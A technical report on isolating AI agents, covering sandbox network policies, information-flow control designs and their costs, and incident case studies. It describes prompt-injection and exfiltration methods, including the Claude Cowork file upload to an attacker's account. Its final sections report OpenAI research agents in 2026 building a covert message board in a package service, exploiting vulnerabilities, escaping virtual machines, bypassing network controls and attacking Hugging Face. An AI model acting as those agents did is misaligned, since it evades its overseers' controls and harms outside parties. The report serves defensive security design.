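The safest starting point for controlling outbound traffic is a sandbox with no route to the internet. On Linux, Claude Code runs each sandboxed command in a network namespace with no outside connection, and traffic can leave only through a proxy on the host. Many programs use a proxy if an environment variable gives its address, but others ignore the variable and try to connect directly. Without a direct route, those programs fail to connect, even to destinations on the allowlist. If the operator had set only the variable and left a direct route open, those programs would have bypassed the filter.

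The proxy applies the allowlist. For an encrypted web connection, a program gives the proxy the hostname it is connecting to, then opens an encrypted tunnel through it. The proxy can compare the hostname with the list, but it cannot see the page requested, the account used or the data sent. It also cannot check that the program uses the tunnel only for that hostname. In domain fronting, a program names a permitted host and then, inside the encrypted connection, requests a different site on the same hosting service.

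A decrypting proxy can inspect the full contents of encrypted requests. The operator installs a certificate that makes programs in the sandbox trust the proxy. The proxy then decrypts each request, checks it and encrypts it again before sending it on. This setup takes more work to maintain, and some programs reject the substitute certificate. The proxy also becomes a valuable target for attackers because it handles the contents of every connection it decrypts.

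A sandbox needs to restrict name lookups as well as connections, because a program that can make arbitrary lookups can use them to send data out. Before connecting to a host by name, a program normally asks the domain name system (DNS) for the host's numeric address. If the name is under an attacker's domain, the lookup may reach a server that the attacker runs, along with any data encoded in the name. Pluto Security, a security company, examined Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, and found that its containers had no direct access to DNS. A separate firewall blocked direct outbound connections.

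Claude Code's proxy looks up a domain name only after approving it. It refuses the connection if the name resolves only to local addresses, such as the address of the developer's machine or the internal one where a cloud server can get its credentials. Before version 2.1.284, the proxy connected to any address an approved name resolved to, so anyone who controlled the name's DNS records could have pointed it at a local service.

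Public package registries accept uploads as well as downloads, so an agent that can reach one may be able to publish there. An operator can instead provide a mirror, a server that supplies copies of packages to the sandbox. If the mirror rejects uploads, the agent can install the packages it needs without being able to publish through it. But a mirror that fetches missing packages on demand needs internet access, so a flaw in it could give the sandbox a route to the internet. The shared services involved in OpenAI's July 2026 incident included a package proxy.

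| Control | What it inspects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Numeric addresses and ports | Which of several sites at one address the program uses, and what it sends |
| Filter on name lookups | The names that programs look up | Connections made directly to a numeric address |
| Hostname proxy | The hostname the program supplies | The account, page and data inside an encrypted connection |
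| Decrypting proxy | The full request, including any credential | Data disguised as ordinary content in a permitted request |
| Package mirror | The name and version of each package | What the package does once it runs |
| Broker | The operation, its target and the session's credential | Whether the user wanted the operation |

An attacker who gets hostile instructions to the model can use any entry on an allowlist until it is removed. In one of Claude Code's modes, the model lists the hosts a command needs, a classifier reviews them along with the command, and the approval expires when the command finishes. An installation step can then reach a package registry without the registry staying reachable for the rest of the task.

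An operator also needs to know which hosts are on the allowlist. Pluto Security reported that Claude Managed Agents added six of Anthropic's infrastructure hosts to the user's configured allowlist, even in the limited networking mode. One was a staging endpoint, a server for testing software before release. Such additions may be harmless, but an operator cannot judge what they permit without knowing about them.

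### How Claude Cowork's boundary moved

Claude Cowork has had three arrangements in less than a year, so it is a useful example of how a product's boundary affects what an agent can reach. Anthropic released it in January 2026 for general office work. Its users are less likely than programmers to understand a shell command, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that did not rely on users to approve exceptions.

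In the first version, the harness's agent loop and everything the agent did ran inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. Anthropic mounted the workspace folder the user had selected and a folder of Claude's settings, and kept the user's credentials outside in the keychain. No process outside the virtual machine could let a command run outside it. In Claude Code, by contrast, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command must run inside it, and a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user can lead that process to make an exception.

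Anthropic made the first change to improve reliability, moving the agent loop onto the host and leaving code execution inside the virtual machine. Previously, when the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working entirely and Claude could not help the user find the fault. Now, if the virtual machine fails, the file and web tools keep working. Shell commands fail with a message that the workspace is unavailable, and they do not run on the host.

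Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, which connect Claude to other programs, out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there, and updates to the virtual machine tended to break them. Some could not run there at all because they had to communicate with programs on the host, such as databases. Anthropic now treats them like other software a user might install, and lets administrators disable them.

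Anthropic judged that moving the loop had minimal effect on security because the virtual machine still restricted the code that Claude ran, but this reasoning doesn't cover the other tools. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, file access, web fetches and local MCP servers run directly on the device, where the desktop app's permission system controls them. In the first version, an error in the file tool could have exposed only what the virtual machine contained. After the move, a similar error could expose anything the app can open, and a malicious MCP server could act like any other installed program. The app's permission checks had therefore become part of the trusted computing base.

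The local virtual machine also proved less restrictive than Anthropic had described. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that nothing on the host was visible apart from the mounted folders. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, researchers at Accomplish AI showed in July that a writable mount exposed the whole Mac, including credential files. Permissions inside the virtual machine had hidden the rest of the host, but a flaw in the guest's kernel let the researchers override them. Techzine reported Accomplish AI's estimate that about half a million people who had used Cowork locally on a Mac before an update from Anthropic were potentially vulnerable. A narrower mount would have exposed fewer files, even with the kernel flaw unrepaired.

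By then Anthropic was already moving Cowork off users' computers. Tasks had run in the cloud by default since 7 July, according to Android Authority's *Claude Cowork lands on web and mobile to handle the office work* (2026). An Anthropic employee quoted in Willison's *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (2026) said users disliked that the local virtual machine took up disk space, drained their batteries and slowed their computers, and that work stopped when they closed their laptops. Individual subscribers have had no local option for new tasks since 6 October, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*.

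Claude Cowork again runs the agent loop and the code together in one temporary sandbox, now on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes a separate sandbox for each session, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends. All the sandbox's traffic goes through an outside proxy that it cannot reconfigure. The sandbox holds tokens that expire within hours. Anthropic's servers call connected services such as email, so the tokens for those services never enter the sandbox.

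The desktop app can still provide files from the user's computer, fetching copies one at a time from folders the user has connected. The app must be open, and it checks each request against the user's permissions. Keeping model-written code off the user's computer means that files previously processed only by local code now go to Anthropic. The change is smaller for files that Claude itself reads, because the model always ran in the cloud.

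### The leak through an approved domain

Hidden instructions in a file in the user's workspace led Claude Cowork to upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The upload involved no escape from the virtual machine and succeeded because the allowlist included Anthropic's own domain, which Cowork needed to function. The security firm PromptArmor disclosed the failure two days after the preview opened, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, noted on 14 January that the allowlist was meant to protect users against this kind of data theft.

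The proxy checked where the request was going but not whose account it would use. The hostile file supplied the attacker's own access key, so Anthropic's servers treated the upload as an ordinary request from the attacker's account. Keeping the user's credentials outside the virtual machine did not help, because the upload used the attacker's key. Better resistance to injection was not enough to stop the attack either. PromptArmor first demonstrated it on a small Claude model, but the attack also worked on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model.

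The researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the same weakness in another Claude product the previous October, according to Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*. Anthropic first responded to the Cowork report by emphasising that users should watch for suspicious actions, then said it would update the virtual machine. The first response was hard to reconcile with Cowork's use of a virtual machine, which was there because users could not be expected to judge what the agent was doing.

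Anthropic fixed this by adding a decrypting proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy forwards requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the session's own token, so it rejects a key that arrives in a file. It also blocks request settings that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers could not distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. However, a program that gained full control of the virtual machine could presumably bypass the proxy. In the later cloud version, the mandatory proxy is outside the sandbox.

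Anthropic concluded that it is better to think of an allowlist entry as granting a capability than as naming a safe destination. When it allowed its own domain, it also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. The same risk applies to code-hosting services, where anyone can open an account and receive files. Anthropic's manual warns that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can let data leave the sandbox. If an allowed service fetches web addresses on request, the sandbox can also use it to reach sites that aren't on the list.

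This conclusion holds for filters that check only hostnames, but not for all allowlists. A hostname filter blocks unknown hosts but permits every function of an allowed host, including functions the service adds later. Anthropic's own fix kept the domain on the list and blocked the harmful function by checking the credential. A broker can restrict access further by offering only a few operations. Writing such rules requires understanding each service in detail, so they are practical for a handful of destinations but not for hundreds.

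### The bug fix under three network policies

Suppose the bug-fixing agent runs in a microVM that contains the harness and a writable copy of the repository. The developer's cloud credentials and other files stay outside, so the hostile page cannot get the agent to read them, whatever the network policy. The repository still contains private source code and a test password left in by mistake. The agent needs to contact the model provider, the code-hosting service and a package registry.

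Under an open network policy, the agent can send the code and the password to the server named on the hostile page. A domain allowlist limited to the three services the agent needs blocks that request. But if the page supplies the attacker's key for one of those services, the proxy lets the request through because the domain is on the list, and the data reaches the attacker's account, as happened with Cowork.

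The third policy ties the allowlist to the session's identity. A proxy decrypts traffic and rejects any request to the model provider that doesn't use the session's own token. A broker allows uploads to only one branch of one repository, and the sandbox can download packages from a mirror but can't upload them. The table is based on the assumption that the proxy also checks the destination inside each encrypted request.

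| What the hostile page attempts | Open network | Domain allowlist | Allowlist tied to the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send files to the attacker's server | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Upload files to the attacker's account at an approved service | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped |
| Reach an unapproved site behind an approved hostname | Not stopped | Not stopped if the proxy checks only hostnames | Stopped |
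| Send data in a name lookup | Not stopped | Stopped only if the sandbox cannot make its own lookups | Stopped only if the sandbox cannot make its own lookups |
| Change another branch or repository with the developer's access | Stopped only if the sandbox holds no credential that allows it | Stopped only if the sandbox holds no credential that allows it | Stopped by the broker |
| Install a malicious package from the approved source | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped only if the mirror excludes that package |
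| Put harmful code in the bug fix | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

Even under the strictest policy, the agent can write to the permitted branch. If the repository is public, uploading the forgotten password there would let anyone read it, including the attacker. The broker would allow the upload because the session is valid and the change is permitted. Preventing this requires removing the password before the task starts, or having someone review the change before the broker uploads it.

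The developer could also avoid most of these rules by reducing the task's need for network access. If the harness runs outside the microVM and the packages are already installed, the code inside needs no network connection. The harness would still have to send command output to the model provider, and any web or upload tools it offered would need the same checks on destination and identity.

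## Keeping untrusted text away from decisions to act

In the bug-fix example, even the strictest network policy let the agent upload private material to its permitted branch, because the broker had no information about why the agent made the request. Stronger isolation of the agent's code would not prevent this. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent and its supervising software in two confidential virtual machines, which the hardware protects from each other and from the host. The supervisor's machine handles all the agent's file and network requests, holds the credentials, applies the policy and keeps the log. These controls are designed to hold even if the agent takes over the kernel of its own virtual machine. On a development board, the prototype generally reduced file-system performance by less than 15% but cut network bandwidth by half or more. The design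 still does not cover misuse of authorised remote services, because Airlock can enforce a policy on a request but does not establish the intent behind it.

Airlock isolates code by limiting which files and services a program can reach. Isolating information means limiting what data can influence and who can receive anything derived from it. An injection that steals data usually involves both an integrity failure, in which untrusted data influences an action it should not, and a confidentiality failure, in which private data reaches the wrong recipient.

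In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that a model will sometimes obey injected text. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current language models, so their patterns restrict what an agent can do.

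### A planner that never reads untrusted data

In the most restrictive pattern, the model only chooses from a fixed menu of actions and never receives the results. A customer-service model might match a request to the action "retrieve a link to the last order". Text inside the order therefore cannot influence the model, but the developer has to write every action in advance.

A more flexible design has the model write its whole plan before it sees any outside data. If a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss, the model plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to send an email to the boss's address. The harness runs only those calls, so a hostile calendar entry cannot add a third or change the recipient, though it can change the email's contents.

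For tasks that require a model to interpret untrusted text, Willison proposed in 2023 that developers use two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable and shows the privileged model only the variable's name. For example, to email a person mentioned in a document, the privileged model requests the person's address from the quarantined model and then calls the email tool with the variable. The software fills in the address when it runs the tool.

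The privileged model never reads the document, so an instruction there cannot change the sequence of actions it plans. The document can still change the values those actions use. For example, it can cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address, and the email would then go to the attacker.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also tracks those values. Its privileged model writes a complete program, which can call tools and pass untrusted text to a quarantined model. According to *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026), the program is in a modified version of Python, and a custom interpreter records how data flows through it. Before each tool call, the interpreter can check whether the policy allows those values to go to that destination. CaMeL could therefore stop an email to an address that came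 from an untrusted document, even though the program called the email tool as planned.

### Separate contexts for separate applications

Developers can also separate applications from one another. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) examines assistants that load several third-party apps into one model's context, where text from one app can change how the model uses another. In one demonstration, a ride-hailing app instructed the model to add $10 to a competitor's fare, and an assistant without isolation did so.

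IsolateGPT gives each app its own process, model instance and memory. A central hub receives the user's request, chooses an app and passes it the data it needs, with the user's permission. If the email app needs a file from the cloud drive, it sends the hub a request in a fixed format. Ordinary software in the hub relays the request once the user consents. The hub also compares the request with a plan it made before any app ran, and warns the user if the plan didn't include it.

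In tests with GPT-4, 20.2% of 1,598 attacks succeeded against the assistant without isolation. With IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission request, always with a warning. These attacks succeed only if the user agrees, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Isolation did not reduce accuracy on the researchers' benchmark tasks, and it added less than 30% to the running time of about three quarters of the queries.

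IsolateGPT does not protect an app from hostile text that the app itself reads. A malicious email can take over the email app, although the user must still approve irreversible actions such as sending a message. In the bug-fix example, one coding app would read both the documentation and the source code, so the hub would have nothing to separate.

Browser agents combine applications in another way, since one browser may be logged in to the user's email, bank and employer at once. *ceLLMate* (2025) describes CellMate, a sandbox that controls the requests a browser sends to websites. It is hard to tell from a click's screen position what the click will do, so CellMate uses an "agent sitemap" to relate a site's requests to meaningful actions. The browser can then limit the agent to the actions a task needs, whatever the agent has read. For example, a policy might let an agent view bank transactions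 but not transfer money. The Chrome implementation blocked whole classes of injection with negligible slowdown, and reasoning models could select suitable policies with high accuracy. A rule about individual requests does not by itself track what the agent has already read, so it would not stop the agent from copying the bank transactions to another permitted site.

### Labels and flow rules

Information-flow control fills this gap by attaching a label to each piece of data and carrying the label over to anything derived from it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a formal account for agents. The essentials are:

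- A label is a pair (i, R), where i is T (trusted) or U (untrusted) and R is the set of parties allowed to read the data.
- Data derived from inputs labelled (i₁, R₁) and (i₂, R₂) has the label (i, R₁ ∩ R₂), where i = T only if i₁ = i₂ = T.
- An action that depends on data labelled (i, R) meets the integrity rule if i = T. If it sends the data to a set of recipients D, it meets the confidentiality rule if D ⊆ R.

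A result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted, and only parties allowed to read every input may read it. An operator can require an action to satisfy both rules, or allow it if it satisfies either one. The second option lets a user deliberately send private data to someone new, as long as no untrusted text has influenced the decision.

It is hard to determine which parts of a model's context influenced its answer, so the harness normally gives the answer the combined label of the whole context. After an agent has read one untrusted web page, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, postpones this by hiding data in a variable whenever the data's label is more restrictive than the context's. The context stays trusted, and the policy can treat each part of a tool call separately. For example, it might require a trusted recipient for a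 message but accept untrusted text in the body. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses the same kind of policy, with separate limits for the choice of tool and each argument.

A shell is harder to control than an email tool because a short command can open hundreds of files and start other programs. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a bubblewrap sandbox. A monitor in the kernel records the files that the command opens, and a proxy identifies the servers that it contacts. Flowsh combines the labels of all these inputs. It checks network requests before sending them, because nobody can take back data that a server has received. It holds file changes in an overlay until the command ends, then applies them if the rules allow it and otherwise asks the user. It also stores each file's label with the file, so untrusted content remains marked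 as untrusted in later sessions.

Similar rules can apply to the bug fix. Suppose the company trusts its own source files but not the documentation page, which outsiders can edit. The code-hosting service may read the source code but not the test password left in a settings file, and the model provider may read everything. The agent can write freely in its workspace, but changes to Git hooks must meet the integrity rule, and network requests must meet at least one of the two rules.

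| What the agent does | Label of its context afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the developer's request | (T, everyone) | Allowed |
| Reads the private source code | (T, {developer, code host}) | Allowed |
| Reads the hostile page | (U, {developer, code host}) | Allowed |
| Tries to change a Git hook | No change | Stopped, because the context is untrusted |
| Tries to send the code to the attacker's server | No change | Stopped, because the context is untrusted and the attacker is not a permitted reader |
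| Writes the bug fix in the workspace | No change | Allowed, and the changed files become untrusted |
| Uploads the bug fix to the code host | No change | Allowed, because the code host is a permitted reader |
| Reads the settings file with the password | (U, {developer}) | Allowed |
| Tries to upload another change to the code host | No change | Stopped, even if the change does not contain the password |

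The last row is a false alarm because the rules record that the agent has seen the password but cannot establish that the new change is free of it. The agent would trigger another false alarm if it tried to download a package from a public registry after reading the hostile page. Kim and colleagues treat a download as a possible leak because the requested address can contain data, and the registry is not permitted to read the source code. The rules also let the agent upload harmful code in the bug fix. An operator could prevent that by requiring uploads to meet the integrity rule, but someone would then have to approve every fix the agent wrote after reading the documentation.

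Stanley and colleagues enforce only confidentiality, so that they don't have to decide which text to trust. Their system, GAAP, keeps private items in a database under names such as "date of birth". The model writes a plan using the names, and an interpreter fills in the values when it runs the plan. Before a plan first sends an item to a recipient, GAAP asks the user for permission and stores the answer. It also logs what it has sent, so if an airline received a passport number yesterday, GAAP treats a confirmation from the airline today as possibly containing it. The confidentiality guarantee holds even if an attacker controls the model's output, provided the user has kept private data out of the prompt. An injection could still make the agent delete or alter something without leaking private data.

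The two systems also differ in how far they prevent leaks through an agent's choices. If an agent sends a second email only when a private file contains a certain word, sending that email reveals something about the file, regardless of the email's text. FIDES does not prevent such leaks. Costa and colleagues argue that doing so would in effect forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret. GAAP covers choices written into a plan. When data decides which branch of an "if" runs, GAAP labels every step with that data until the branches rejoin. The plan continues when GAAP blocks a call, so that the refusal does not reveal information either.

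### What the designs cost in completed tasks

The rows below show what each design changed, but they cannot be used to rank the systems because the main tests used different models and attacks. AgentDojo is a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted prompt injections, and AgentDyn contains tasks that take unexpected turns.

| System | Test and model | Attacks, without and with the system | Tasks completed, without and with the system |
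|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES (2025) | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 152 successes, then 0 | 70–99% across four settings, then 41–59% |
| GAAP (2026) | Its own 20 tasks with seven attacks, plus AgentDojo and AgentDyn for usefulness, GPT-5.6-Sol | All seven attacks worked on some tasks, then none worked | About the same on AgentDojo and 10% lower on AgentDyn |
| Flowsh, no approvals (2026) | 17 office and research tasks with 19 attacks, GPT-6.2 Sol | 100%, then 0% | 94.1%, then 58.8% |
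| Flowsh, no approvals (2026) | Terminal-Bench, 89 command-line tasks, GPT-6.2 Sol | Not tested | 77.9%, then 61.8% |

The FIDES figures are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4o is an old model that readily followed injected instructions and sometimes confused the variables. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with o1, a later reasoning model, compared with 41% for GPT-4o.

Kim and colleagues used a more demanding security test, in which the attacker dictated everything the model produced as soon as a hostile text reached it. Flowsh's result therefore does not depend on how well GPT-6.2 Sol resists injection. They also tested a conventional sandbox based on Claude Code's settings, which stopped 36 of 39 attacks and completed 76.5% of the office and research tasks. The three that succeeded all used the same method, changing a file of commands for a code editor. On these tasks,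 Flowsh stopped the few attacks that the sandbox missed but completed considerably less of the work.

Most of that loss disappeared when Flowsh could request approval. It completed 88.2% of the office and research tasks, with 1.2 requests per completed task, compared with 6.7 for a permissive sandbox that requested approval for every action it could not guarantee to be safe. On Terminal-Bench the figures were 0.4 and 9.7. However, these tests used an ideal approver, which refused exactly the actions that the attack had influenced. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has verified whether Flowsh's information helps real users decide correctly.

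The Terminal-Bench result is also weak evidence about private code. The researchers labelled all its task files trusted and public, so there was no private data for the confidentiality rule to protect. On the office and research tasks, Flowsh without approvals completed every run that involved only trusted data or only public data. It completed just 6 of the 27 runs that, like the bug fix, combined untrusted and private data.

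Tracking information takes time as well. Flowsh lengthened tasks by 17 to 34%. GAAP took an average of 188 seconds per task, compared with 28 for an unprotected agent, and cost 2.9 times as much, partly because the model wrote out branches of a plan that it never used.

### Tasks whose plan depends on untrusted text

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of actions would complete it whatever the data contained, as with forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague. Checking those emails for a meeting request and creating a calendar event if there is one is data-dependent, because the planner needs information from the emails to choose the next step. By their count, 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and about 43% of its banking and messaging tasks are data-dependent.

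One solution is to pass the planner as little information as possible. The quarantined model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no, or choose from a short list. A yes or no can hardly carry an instruction, so the policy can let the planner act on it. The attacker may still control that answer, but can only choose between two courses of action that were already in the plan.

A coding agent needs far more than a yes or no answer to fix a bug. It reads an error message, forms a theory, looks something up and tries again. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that the agent could receive outside documentation only as a strictly formatted description of a library's functions, for example with names of at most 30 characters. An injection would be unlikely to survive the conversion, but the agent would lose the explanations and examples that make documentation useful.

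CaMeL struggles particularly with tasks whose later steps depend on earlier results, because it requires the whole program in advance. Stanley and colleagues report that AgentDyn tested CaMeL and found it completed none of the tasks. GAAP instead lets the model see selected results and write a new plan, and it labels every later action with whatever private data the model has seen. GAAP can do this because it does not try to keep untrusted text from influencing the plan. Designs that do try must hide the text from the planner, accept a narrow summary of it or interrupt the user.

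Wang and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks hide this choice. Most benchmark tasks state everything the agent needs in the user's prompt, so a defence can score well by ignoring whatever the agent reads afterwards. The researchers built a benchmark, AgentPI, whose tasks legitimately require the agent to act on what it finds, and tested eight defences on it. None combined high trustworthiness, high usefulness and low delay. Some defences that restrict actions cost up to three times as much as the unprotected agent, or refused so early that the agent could not complete complex tasks.

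### Wrong labels

A flow rule is only as accurate as the labels it uses. In the FIDES tests, Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. They did this to get a clear baseline, but it meant the labels matched the attacks in advance. The zero in the table therefore shows that FIDES enforced its rules, but not how often an operator would label data correctly without knowing where the attack will come from.

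Flowsh's test configuration treats package registries as trusted, although strangers can publish on many of them. Suppose an agent has read only trusted files and then installs a malicious package. The install command still counts as trusted, so if the policy lets trusted contexts send private data to anyone, the package's code could send it to any server the sandbox can reach. Kim and colleagues note that an operator can remove this exception so that private data may go only to permitted readers, but the user would then have to approve more harmless requests.

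Labels can also be too broad. Flowsh gives everything from one server the same label, so it cannot distinguish a maintainer's code on GitHub from a stranger's comment. Labeling GitHub trusted would let the comment steer the agent, but labeling it untrusted would affect most coding tasks. Outgoing data has the same problem. If the permitted readers include Anthropic's domain, an upload to an attacker's account at that domain satisfies the confidentiality rule, just as such an upload satisfied Claude Cowork's allowlist.

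GAAP avoids trust labels but relies on descriptions of each tool, which state who receives the data and what the tool may return. Stanley and colleagues propose that an open-source community write and check these descriptions. Without one, GAAP assumes the worst case and might ask whether the user wants to share the whole file system with everyone the email service can reach, which Stanley and colleagues consider an unreasonable question. Even with descriptions, GAAP asked 57 questions during one test task when it did not save earlier answers, and 7 when it did.

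### Sub-agents and their summaries

Agents often delegate reading to a sub-agent, a second model instance with its own context, and work from its summary. A hostile page can control what the sub-agent writes, but a harness might still trust the summary more than the page itself because it comes from the developer's own system. If the sub-agent writes that setup requires collecting credentials, the main agent receives the attacker's instruction without any sign of where it came from.

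Under Costa and colleagues' rules, a summary inherits the labels of everything the sub-agent read, so delegating the reading does not make the text trusted. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also limit the form of the sub-agent's answer. To find this month's invoices, for example, an agent can assign one sub-agent to each file and accept only a yes or no from each. Malicious text in a file can then cause that file to be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it cannot affect how the agent treats the other files.

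Keeping the planner away from the source also prevents it from detecting suspicious answers. In one of GAAP's tests, a plan used a quarantined model to find the latest email about resetting a password for a company called TechServices. The model picked a message from an unsafe AOL address, and the plan used that message because it had no step for checking the sender. A planner that had read the message might have detected the unsafe address, but reading it would also have exposed the planner to any instruction inside.

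Labels can also disappear when data leaves the system that assigned them. Beurer-Kellner et al. warn that a quarantined model drafting a reply can include an injection aimed at the user's colleagues, whose assistants will receive what looks like an ordinary message from a known sender. Flowsh stores its labels on the developer's machine, and Git does not upload them with the code. A colleague's agent that later downloads the bug fix will get code from a trusted account, with no record that the developer's agent wrote it after reading a stranger's page.

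## Separating runs that share services: the OpenAI incident of 2026

A hostile instruction can pass from one agent to another through any service they both use, even when each agent has its own sandbox. Suppose two developers at the same company each ask an agent to fix a bug. The agents run in separate microVMs but download packages from the same internal service, which also accepts uploads. The first agent reads the hostile documentation page, follows its instructions and uploads a copy of the text to the package service. The second agent finds the text while looking for a package, even though neither agent has left its microVM and the second developer's repository never contained the page.

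A run is one agent's work on one task, from the start until the operator discards the sandbox. Two runs are isolated if nothing that one writes can reach the other. OpenAI's research environment failed to keep runs isolated in 2026. From May, agents there exchanged notes through a package service, and in July they used it to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share models and datasets.

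### How separate runs become connected

Three kinds of shared resource commonly connect runs whose containers are intact:

- A package cache keeps a copy of each package that a run requests, so that later runs can get it faster. A run changes the cache whenever it requests something new, even if it has no permission to upload. Other runs can detect the change if they can list the cache's contents or measure how quickly a package arrives.
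- A shared credential makes all runs look the same to the service that accepts it. The service then has no basis for giving each run separate storage, and its records do not show which run wrote a file.
- A common log collects output from many runs. If agents can search it when they investigate an error, one run's error message can carry an instruction to another.

These are versions of the leaks through stored files that Lampson described in 1973. The kernel or virtual machine does not block them because the operator has permitted each request. Testing the containers one at a time would also miss them, since the connection appears only when two runs use the service.

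An operator can give each run its own credential and storage, and delete both when the run ends. Each run then has to download packages that a shared cache would already hold. The operator can instead fill a read-only mirror in advance, so that requests leave nothing behind for other runs to find. This fails when a task needs a package that nobody anticipated.

### The environment before the incident

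OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 describes a container service that gave each training or evaluation run its own container. An agent could have a shell, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately. Some tasks allowed no internet access, while others allowed limited browsing through a web cache with central rules.

The containers got packages from internal mirrors instead of public registries. The main mirror was JFrog's Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran on its own servers. Artifactory could contact the internet to fetch packages, although the containers connected to it were supposed to have no internet access. Many runs logged in to Artifactory with the same credential.

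According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another. But the technical report lists the risks for the network controls as uncontrolled outbound traffic, forbidden destinations and poor visibility of a model's network activity, and does not mention communication between runs.

### Notes in the package service, May to July

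The first exchanges came from broken tasks. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, although it had no internet access. It tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, but wrote a file there in the process. On 12 May, another agent that lacked a file it needed left a note asking other agents to upload it. From 13 May, more agents found such notes and added their own. The shared credential allowed all of this, so the agents did not have to exploit any vulnerability. Agents had written files to the service as early as 20 April, according to OpenAI's event log.

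By 26 May, agents had used a vulnerability in Artifactory to make it contact the internet for them, relying partly on information in the notes. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed some of the notes and the forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the collection of notes, which OpenAI calls the message board, or understand its importance.

On 26 June, agents exploited a second vulnerability to gain administrator access with the shared credential. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran it without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

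On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. The staff who responded traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The agents continued for another week, until their activity overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage late on 4 July.

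OpenAI investigated the next day and found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. It shut down the compromised installation and replaced it with a rebuilt one on 6 July. It also removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable functions and reported the administrator-access vulnerability to JFrog. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

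### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 8 July, agents reached the internet through Artifactory again and created a new message board by writing messages in the names of folders. Removing the shared credential did not prevent this because the service let them create folders without logging in.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains how the runs found one another. The researchers, from the evaluation organisation METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, examined more than a thousand transcripts at OpenAI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be completely isolated. Some of them searched Artifactory for a way to cheat, usually because their tasks were impossible, and noticed that the cache showed what other runs had fetched. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents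 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Agents mostly sought help with tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Removing broken tasks therefore also gives agents less reason to try to get around the sandbox, although some hard tasks will always look impossible to an agent.

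On 9 July, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machines in which their containers ran. One then tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The agent got around those controls by going through Artifactory, the package service.

The next day, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet and shared them on the message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took control of at least one underlying machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents used an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, while others used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold to customers.

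According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attackers got in through the company's data-processing pipeline, where an untrusted input, a malicious dataset, caused a server to run code. They then collected credentials there and used them to reach several internal clusters (groups of machines that run services together).

Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July without knowing who had operated the agents. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to discover that agents had also attacked its own research systems. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the breach. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

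### What passed from one run to another

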